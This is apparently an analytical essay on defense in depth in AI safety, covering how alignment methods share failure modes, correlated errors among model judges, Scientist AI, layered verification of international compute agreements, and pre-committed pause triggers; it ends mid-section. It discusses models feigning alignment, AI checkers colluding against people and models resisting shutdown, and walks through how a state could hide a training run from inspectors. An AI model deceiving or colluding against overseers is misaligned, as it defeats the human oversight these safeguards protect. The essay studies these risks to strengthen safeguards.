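The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article in *Risk Analysis* that hiring more guards could make nuclear facilities less secure. One reason is that a guard can be the attacker, as in 1984, when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outside attack, each guard independently misses one attack in ten, and each has a 0.1% chance of being a traitor who can let attackers in. With one guard, the chance of a breach is about 1.1%. A second guard reduces it to 0.3%, but a third raises it slightly, and with ten guards it is back to about 1%. The guards protect the facility only if none of them is a traitor, and each added guard makes that less likely.

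People may also work less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. If one guard alone catches 90% of intruders, but adding a second makes both relax so that each catches only 70%, together they still miss 9%, compared with 10% for the single guard. If each catches less than about 68%, the two together do worse than one guard alone.

Sagan's third concern is that people who feel better protected take more risks. The 777 may be an example, because Boeing reportedly used the aircraft's backups to argue for relaxing another safeguard. Boeing had agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to make test flights only with finished flight-control computers. A month after its test laboratory opened in 1993, Boeing told the agency that it would have to fly with unfinished ones. According to unnamed officials and program workers in The Seattle Times'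 *Computer With Wings* (1995), Boeing said the aircraft had so many layers of backup that the change wouldn't matter. The final version of the key software arrived 11 months late, four weeks before the first delivery. The FAA's experts called the changes reasonable, and one of its senior officials described the 777 as the safest airplane ever delivered.

Redundancy can still be worthwhile. The danger of traitors applies only if the added layer can itself cause harm. An auditor who can read a company's test results but can't copy its AI model adds little risk of theft, while every extra organization that holds a copy adds some. A flight computer could also do harm by moving a control surface the wrong way, so each Airbus computer has a second channel that can disconnect it.

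Machines don't shirk, and people shirk less when they don't know who else is checking or when they answer personally for what they miss. An employer can also test each guard separately, so that a colleague's vigilance doesn't hide a guard's lapse. Riskier behavior is harder to prevent, because people who want to go faster can always cite the backups as a reason. One remedy is to fix the amount of testing in advance and refuse to reduce it because other safeguards exist. The 777's original test plan contained such a condition, but the FAA let Boeing drop it when the schedule slipped.

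## How far seven alignment methods share their weaknesses

Airbus could give its second type of flight computer a different processor, team and specification. AI developers have less room to make their safeguards differ, because the leading models are all trained in much the same way. A developer trains a neural network to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and adjusts it using feedback on its output. Most alignment methods, which aim to make the model act as people intend, are additions to this standard process.

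Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods to see which conditions could make several fail at once. They released the analysis in October 2025 and published it in July 2026. It covers training and design methods, but not the monitoring, testing and regulation that could back them up.

### Seven methods and seven failure modes

The methods are:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.
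- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another model does the rating, following principles that people wrote.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may end up better at the task than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside the network that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
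- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined work, and the cycle repeats.

The failure modes are conditions in which a method has a real chance of failing:

- Safety tax: developers can't or won't pay what the method costs.
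- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden leaps.
- Deceptive alignment: early in its development, a model starts pretending to share people's goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another work together against people.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
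- Bad generalization: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the method. Brackets mark where Dung and Mai's written explanation conflicts with their table.

| Method | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
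| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear [yes] | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no [yes] | no [yes] | no | no | yes |

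The Dung and Mai preprint had the same disagreements between text and table, and they remain in the published version. The ones about iterated amplification matter most. Dung and Mai write that AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a failure mode of the method. Later they name debate and Scientist AI as the only methods not exposed to deceptive alignment, so the mistake is probably in the table. They also write that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but with the corrections, iterated amplification has four and representation engineering has two.

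| Pair of methods | Shared failure modes, by the table | Shared failure modes, by the text |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 6 | 6 |
| RLHF and RLAIF | 5 | 5 |
| RLAIF and debate | 5 | 5 |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 2 | 2 |
| RLAIF and iterated amplification | 1 | 3 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF and Scientist AI | 0 | 1 |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization fit most easily into the standard recipe, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. RLHF differs from the other two only in that people do the rating, so the model has no AI rater to collude with.

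Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. But the pair is weaker than it looks, because only one of the two methods would still work under each of the other five technical conditions. Representation engineering could fail if a model is deceptively aligned, and debate could fail if AI systems collude, so both could fail if these conditions arose together. That is quite possible, since a model that only pretends to share people's goals would have a reason to collude.

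All these entries are Dung and Mai's judgments, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. For instance, debate's good mark on deceptive alignment rests on mathematical results about idealized debates, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained this way. A "yes" can mean anything from a modest chance of failure to near certainty, and two methods with the same "yes" might fail on different occasions. The counts are a reasonable guide to what to test first, but they don't estimate how often two methods would fail together.

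### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often different language models give the same wrong answers, which is a narrower question. It is relevant to the table because RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization can both use one model to supervise another, and a supervisor is unlikely to correct a mistake it would make itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In another comparison, of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

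Random choice is a lenient baseline because even unrelated models would tend to pick the more plausible wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this by using other models' answers to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong option. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

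Buying models from different companies provides limited protection against shared failures. In the 71-model comparison, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 2 percentage points when two models had the same developer, and by more than 5 points when one model's accuracy increased by one standard deviation. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), failures were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. Using better models may therefore make safeguards less independent, even if each one becomes more reliable.

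The overlap depends on the task. A correlation of 0 means one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors by versions of the same two models correlated at 0.74 across 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so adding a person to a group of models may bring more independence than adding another model.

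Comparing models two at a time can also hide the worst case. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 math problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a shared failure. Still, Chen proves that groups of models with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail together. Counting shared failure modes pair by pair has the same limitation. Bad generalization adds only one to any pair's total, but it threatens six of the seven methods at once.

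### When models judge other models

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, and the grades often become training feedback. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked as correct 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for differences in accuracy.

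Goel and colleagues also tested weak-to-strong training on 12 pairs of models. The stronger model gained more on tasks where it differed more from its supervisor. This suggests that the method works less well when the two models share blind spots, which supports Dung and Mai's general concern.

Using a panel of judges to correct for one judge's bias works less well when the judges make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculates that the panel would have reached about 94% if the judges had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such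 case.

Kohli summarizes the loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, which here is about 2.6. The test treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but those people often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared errors may be cases where models read a sentence differently from most people.

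*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges. Each judge picked the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset.

| Panel | Average judge, RewardBench | Effective judges | Majority vote | Average judge, PKU-SafeRLHF | Effective judges | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
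| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% | 65% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% | 68% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

When GPT, Claude and Grok judged pairs from RewardBench, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges with this correlation are each wrong on 8% of pairs, both are wrong on about 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. In the beta-factor model, they share more than half of their errors, versus 10% in the earlier example. On the safety data, the three judges' majority vote did worse than the average judge.

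The small models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the leading models (0.07). Adding the small models to the panel improved the majority vote on the safety data, but on RewardBench the larger panel did not beat GPT, Claude and Grok. A plausible reason is that the leading models were right 92% of the time on RewardBench, so the small models' many extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of their independence.

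Majority voting may also be the wrong way to use such a panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A safeguard that lets any one judge raise an alarm could use some of the correct judgments that voting discards, but it would also raise more false alarms.

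Choosing judges for their differences could also help. Tieman and Markou measured how similar pairs of models were by compressing their answers with ordinary file-compression software. Two texts share patterns if they compress much better together than apart. The least similar pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the answers' meaning were almost unrelated to shared errors. The test needs no access to a model's inner workings, so an outside auditor could run it.

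These studies measured ordinary mistakes, mostly on questions with known answers. None tested whether two alignment methods fail together, and the results provide little evidence about models that deliberately deceive their supervisors. They do undermine the assumption that a different company's model is an independent check.

### The price of unusual methods

Companies have good commercial reasons to use RLHF because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Iterated amplification requires a person to divide up every task, which is slow and expensive. Debate involves long exchanges and a human judge, though a model could replace the judge. Developers would have to train Scientist AI in a new way. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They argue that these drawbacks exist but do not measure them.

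If that is right, a company in a race has reason to choose the methods that are most likely to fail together. The safety tax also differs from the other failure modes because it can stop a company from using a method at all. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share no clear technical weakness, but a single decision to keep up with a rival could rule out both. Representation engineering is a partial exception to the pattern because it is easy to add and has only two failure modes in the table.

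Unusual methods can also be hard to combine with ordinary ones. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas the standard recipe produces most abilities before alignment. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case the standard recipe starts to produce models that resist shutdown. Someone would still have to fund the development of these methods in advance.

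They see publicly funded projects as better placed to do this, and Scientist AI is now the main test of that idea. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, LawZero began with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by the time of the Gates Foundation grant. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, as BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

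This is a lot of money for alignment research, though little compared with what the leading AI companies spend on computing. A joint British and Canadian program that the Government of Canada (2025) announced a year earlier offered grants of up to $1.8 million. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect its work from both market and government pressure. That should reduce pressure from investors, but most of its money would now come from two governments, and an election in either country could change that government's priorities.

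### One strong argument or many weak layers

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD would rather have one strong, fairly simple argument that a superintelligent system is aligned than many independent but fuzzier ones. People could check each step of a simple argument. Extra layers make the whole harder to understand and may barely slow an opponent who can probe each one.

LawZero is attempting an argument of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would distinguish what people have claimed from what is true, so that the system treats people's goals and lies as things to explain rather than behavior to copy. Training would never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. A separate guardrail would use the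 system's predictions to withhold any answer that looked too likely to cause harm.

The safety argument is that the system could cause a disaster despite the guardrail only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which only a tiny share of possible systems would do. Training takes no account of the consequences of answers, so it doesn't directly favor those systems. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

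One advantage of this argument is that readers can see where it might fail. The proof does not cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes, and it measures safety against what the system could reasonably infer from its data, but those data may omit a hazard. The paper also lists requirements for the step of sorting claims from facts but does not give a finished method for doing it. Dung and Mai raise the more basic doubt that goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system. They also warn that a mathematical guarantee can define safety too narrowly, or apply only to a system that nobody wants to use.

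OscarD concedes that strong arguments are hard to find and that any of them may contain an unnoticed flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a proof rests on a false assumption, and that disaster follows if it does. Checking the logic again won't reduce that risk. A second safeguard that fails one time in five would reduce the chance of disaster to 1%, provided it doesn't depend on the same assumption. Another commenter pointed out that safety engineers add a second barrier even behind a very good one. OscarD replied that limited budgets force a choice. That is a poor reason to skip a second layer that is truly different, though it is a fair reason to skip a tenth similar one.

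It is still unknown whether Scientist AI would really differ from the models it guards. It would probably learn from much of the same human writing, so it could make the same honest mistakes, which the proof does not cover. Once LawZero has a version to test, researchers could give Scientist AI and a model it guards the same questions and count how often both are wrong, as Hossain and colleagues did with judges.

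## Six layers for verifying an international AI agreement

If two states agree to limit AI development, each will worry that the other is cheating. An AI agreement may therefore be impossible without verification, which means checking that everyone obeys. Diplomacy has so far produced looser promises. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). That month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argued that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of AI risks.

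*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025), from the research organization RAND, describes a detailed design for such checks with six "largely independent" layers. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people. The design covers only large-scale computing, defined as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months.

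### Four claims to check

Each state would declare its large computing clusters and the work it did on them. Inspectors would then have to confirm four claims:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large job.
4. The state has no undeclared clusters.

A state that wants to cheat needs to get only one false claim past the inspectors and will pick the one they check worst, so the four checks are in series and the design is only as strong as the weakest. The layers are meant to work in parallel. Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that together cover all four claims, so each layer should be able to catch any large violation alone.

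### How the layers work

AI chips could help monitor their own use. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of the code, data and model in each job. Manufacturers could also address undeclared clusters by building chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a license. A state could defeat this layer by finding a security flaw or by getting the chip's designer to plant one. Security flaws are common. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024.

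Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that inspectors can check whether it fits the declared job. A tap between servers has to handle about 100 gigabytes a second. The flow between individual chips is roughly ten times larger, and engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware to tap it. A state could also encrypt the traffic or send it by an untapped route. Baker and colleagues say that proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is still an unsolved problem.

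Another layer uses sensors that measure quantities such as power and temperature. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared jobs, then check whether those jobs account for all the computing that the sensor readings suggest took place. This comparison is hard because a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its capacity. A state could declare a program full of useless steps, skip them, and use the time saved for something else. The check can also raise false alarms, since an honest state with inefficient programs may be unable to account for all its chips' time.

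The remaining layers depend on people. In a whistleblower program, employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so their employer couldn't tell which of them had reported something. Interviewers would question the same employees and look for contradictions and slips. National intelligence agencies would use spies, hacking and intercepted messages. Their work is the only one of these layers that wouldn't need the other state's cooperation.

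All three work better when many people know about a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could confine a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and this becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### A hidden training run

Suppose a state bought 5,000 H100s, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, before the agreement and never declared them. It now uses them to train a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) in an ordinary-looking building. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses perhaps 40% of that, so the run takes 5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them set a limit on training, and this run would exceed the limit in two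 of those.

**Chip features.** These chips are too old to have a licensing lock. They run normally, and any records they keep stay in the building.

**Network taps and sensors.** Nobody has installed either in a building the inspectors don't know about, so the equipment at declared sites works perfectly but detects nothing. To help find undeclared clusters, Baker and colleagues also include in these two layers locked server cases and checks on the location and owner of randomly sampled chips, from factory to scrapyard. Both are much easier to apply to new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to an owner through public sources. They expect further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for, and this run needs half a percent of those.

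**Whistleblowers.** This layer has a much better chance. Engineers, builders, electricians, guards, purchasing staff and suppliers would each know something. But the state has a say in which employees visit the inspectors, and it would leave these people out. Inspectors could check the list of employees against publications and social media to see who is missing. The most likely source might be a supplier's employee in another country who is puzzled by a large order for cooling equipment.

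**Interviews.** Interviews might point to a violation if, for example, an engineer at a declared company can't explain where a colleague has gone. But everyone who knows the answer would have been told to lie, and some would do so convincingly.

**Intelligence.** The cluster would draw about 5 megawatts. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searches satellite images for data centers found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest sites need conspicuous cooling towers, but smaller ones can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket. Spies and intercepted messages could still expose the project.

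For this violation, then, the six layers amount to only three. If each layer missed half of all violations and the failures were independent, all six would miss a violation 1.6% of the time, and three would miss it 12.5% of the time. If the same secrecy made all three fail together, they would miss it 50% of the time.

Hiding the run inside a declared data center would be much harder, because the state would have to make the chips' records, the network traffic and the power readings all consistent with the same false account. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore do better to use the unknown building. Inspectors might get another chance to detect the run if the state later moved the model to a declared data center for wide use, because they could ask for its training history. The state could avoid this by using the model only in secret.

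Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s, which is a problem for a design meant to cover "thousands of chips." The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better than published research suggests.

### What the layers share

The table shows how six events would affect the layers, judging from how Baker and colleagues describe them.

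| Event | Chip features | Network taps | Sensors | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state uses chips that nobody has tracked | fail | fail | fail | work | work | works |
| The state expels the inspectors | weakened | fail | fail | weakened | fail | works |
| The chip's designer secretly helps the state | fail | weakened | weakened | work | work | works |
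| Installers or guards tamper with seals and cameras | weakened | fail | fail | work | work | works |
| Developers train across thousands of consumer devices | fail | fail | fail | work | work | works |
| A small, loyal team does the work | work | work | work | fail | fail | weakened |

Expelling the inspectors would end the verification openly, while the other five events could all happen unnoticed.

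A crooked chip designer mainly threatens the chip features, but a hidden flaw could also falsify inspectors' results if they rerun jobs on the same kind of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on hardware from a supplier the inspectors trust. Tracking new chips is feasible because the wider supply chain is highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory these need. If a manufacturer outside the agreement began to produce advanced AI chips in quantity, both the tracking and the licensing locks would lose much of their value.

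The six layers in the table seem to fall into two groups of three. Untracked chips defeat the technical layers, and a small, loyal team defeats most of the human ones. A state that planned to cheat would arrange both, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge several of these links. They write that chip locks are only partly redundant, because someone must first find the factories and perhaps the older clusters by other means. They also say many technical methods "face shared challenges" in securing hardware and software. They call the six layers largely independent because each has its own assumptions and tradeoffs, but having different assumptions and tradeoffs is closer to diversity than to independence. They based their judgment on published research, their own attempts to find ways around each method, and 18 expert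 interviews. Nobody has measured how often the layers would fail together.

They also make a good argument that the human layers protect the technical ones. Changing a chip's design or breaking a seal takes accomplices, any of whom could talk. But this is another way the layers depend on each other. A state that keeps its people quiet disables the whistleblower program and also makes it safer to tamper with the chips and sensors. The combination is still better than technical layers alone, though weaker than six independent layers would be.

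### Readiness and price

The three human layers, whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage, could start soonest because they have long histories and require no new hardware. The technical layers need much more work. If the security features in today's chips prove inadequate, states may have to replace the chips. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Precise monitoring with taps or sensors could require one device per chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be cheaper but would make violations easier to hide.

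Verification also creates political risks. Whoever issues the chips' licenses could switch off another country's AI, and a network tap could also be used for spying. Baker and colleagues propose that several parties approve any shutdown and that both sides inspect the devices. These precautions would reduce the danger but add more steps that have to work.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches similar conclusions about timing. It finds that states could verify some kinds of agreement with existing hardware, but not the kind the six layers are designed for.

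| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | yes | yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | the same |
| Regulate computing in data centers | no | yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | no | maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

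The "yes" for data centers is encouraging because Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites. One version of their plan combines simple monitoring devices with a data center that both sides have checked, where they could analyze secret information. That would save money, but sabotage or a dispute at the shared site could stop much of the analysis at once. The two reports are also not entirely independent, since Miles Brundage contributed to both and Harack commented on the RAND paper.

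Progress since then has been small in scale. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that the technical mechanisms behind international proposals did not yet exist "at governance grade". In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that puts network taps on one rack of NVIDIA chips and reruns samples of the chips' work.

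Taps at the outer edge of a data center look affordable. Naci Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), puts their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center, though tapping the traffic inside is harder. Researchers have also found ways to depend less on chip suppliers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't require a chip both sides trust and that separates the devices that record evidence from the computers that evaluate it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has the same aim, but doesn't cover the search for undeclared clusters. If new designs keep leaving out that search, states could end up monitoring known data centers very well while missing undeclared ones.

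The startup Lucid Computing may be running the most useful pilot for judging whether the layers fail independently. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to fool the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says one purpose is to learn which combinations of evidence survive attack, and at what cost. The test can show whether a single trick fools both a network tap and a power sensor, which until now has been a matter of expert judgment, but not whether a government could stop a few hundred people from revealing a secret.

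## Triggers that act without a fresh decision

Detecting a violation of an AI agreement protects nobody until someone acts on it, and whoever has to act will have reasons to wait. The evidence will be incomplete, a halt will cost money immediately, and nobody may ever see the harm it prevented. A company's safety team, auditor and monitoring software might all detect the same danger, but if they can only warn the chief executive, all three safeguards fail when that person hesitates.

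A pre-committed trigger lets people make the decision before a crisis, when they are calmer. Suppose leaders fail to act in 20% of crises. If a trigger also fails in 20% of crises, but for unrelated reasons such as a faulty measurement, both fail in only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if the leaders can override the trigger, and do so whenever they would have failed to act, both fail in 20% of crises and the trigger adds no protection.

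### The parts of a trigger

Any trigger has five parts:

1. what is measured
2. who measures it
3. the threshold
4. the action that follows
5. who may override it

An automatic trigger can still depend on leaders' judgment through its threshold, its measurements or the rules for changing it. If the threshold is "unacceptable risk", someone has to decide on the day whether the risk is unacceptable. A company that measures its own models can avoid an unwelcome halt by interpreting the results generously, without overriding the trigger. Anyone who can rewrite the rule at short notice can override it. People also forgive a false alarm more easily if the triggered action does little harm, as with a needless 15-minute pause in trading. Nobody could undo the needless destruction of a data center, a threat included in some treaty proposals.

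### Stock markets, failing banks and pandemic bonds

Governments and markets have used triggers like these for decades, with mixed results.

| | US stock market | Chinese stock market, 2016 | Failing US banks | World Bank pandemic bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the last close | Move in the CSI 300 share index since the last close | A bank's capital relative to its assets | Deaths, spread to a second country, growth in cases |
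| **Who measures** | Exchanges, automatically | Exchanges, automatically | The bank, checked by examiners | An outside modeling firm, using World Health Organization data |
| **Threshold** | 7%, 13% and 20% | 5% and 7% | Five grades, the lowest at 2% | At least 250 deaths, 20 of them in a second country, and 12 weeks |
| **Action** | 15-minute halt; at 20%, close for the day | 15-minute halt; at 7%, close for the day | Restrictions, then closure, normally within 90 days | Up to $196 million for a coronavirus |
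| **Who may override** | In practice, nobody on the day | The securities regulator | The bank's regulator, if the deposit insurer agrees | Nobody |

US exchanges halted all trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, when fear of the coronavirus drove a stock index down past thresholds that trigger an automatic halt. The only earlier halt under these rules was in October 1997. Nobody had to decide whether the fall was serious enough, and nobody could dispute the measurement, because the index is public and updated by the second. The exchanges and their regulator had revised the thresholds after the 1997 halt and again after a sudden crash in 2010, both times between crises.

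It is harder to show that the halts helped. The index never reached the 13% threshold, but it closed down 12% on March 16. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. But its members were judging their own system, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

China copied the idea at the start of 2016 and abandoned it within a week. On the first trading day, January 4, the market fell 5% and trading paused. When it reopened, the market fell to the 7% threshold within minutes. On January 7 trading lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

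The measurement and the automatic halt both worked in China, so the problem was the thresholds. Chinese shares had fallen by 5% on several days the previous summer, so an ordinary bad day could trigger the first threshold. The second was only two percentage points higher. Once trading resumed, anyone who feared being unable to sell until the next day had reason to sell at once, which pushed prices toward the second threshold. An override was useful in this case because it let the regulator withdraw a bad rule after four days.

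During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the delay added to losses that cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 by taking away much of the regulators' discretion. As a bank's capital falls, they must now restrict its dividends and growth, and they must normally close it within 90 days once its capital drops to 2% of its assets. A regulator who wants to take a different action needs the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which has a reason to refuse because it pays when a bank fails.

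This is a sensible override, but the rules measure the wrong thing or measure it too late. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the banks that had gone through the process and failed since 2008. All of them caused losses to the insurance fund, and the losses were about as large, relative to assets, as those of failed banks that had not gone through it. Regulators did tell the GAO that the rules encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But by the time a bank reports low capital, its bad loans are usually years old. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when it failed in March 2023. The rules had let it ignore about $15 billion of losses on its bonds, nearly as much as its entire capital.

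The World Bank's pandemic bonds failed in a different way. Investors who bought them in 2017 received high interest and agreed to give up money to poor countries if a pandemic met certain conditions. The conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks, but they also meant that the bonds paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people, because too few died in any second country.

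For the coronavirus, the 12-week wait ruled out any payment before late March 2020, and the last condition to be met was a statistical test of how fast cases were growing. The modeling firm confirmed on April 17 that the outbreak qualified, 78 days after the World Health Organization had declared an emergency. By then the world had about two million confirmed cases. The $196 million went to 64 countries, or about $3 million each. Officials followed the rule, but its designers had guarded so carefully against triggering a payment by mistake that the money came too late to help contain the disease, and nobody had the power to release it sooner.

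Of the four, the American market halt relies least on anyone's judgment. But prices are easy to measure and a needless halt is easy to reverse, advantages that an AI trigger would lack. Dangerous AI capabilities are more like a bank's health, which outsiders have to infer from late and partial figures that the bank supplies.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

AI companies began publishing their own triggers in September 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards for models of a given capability. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

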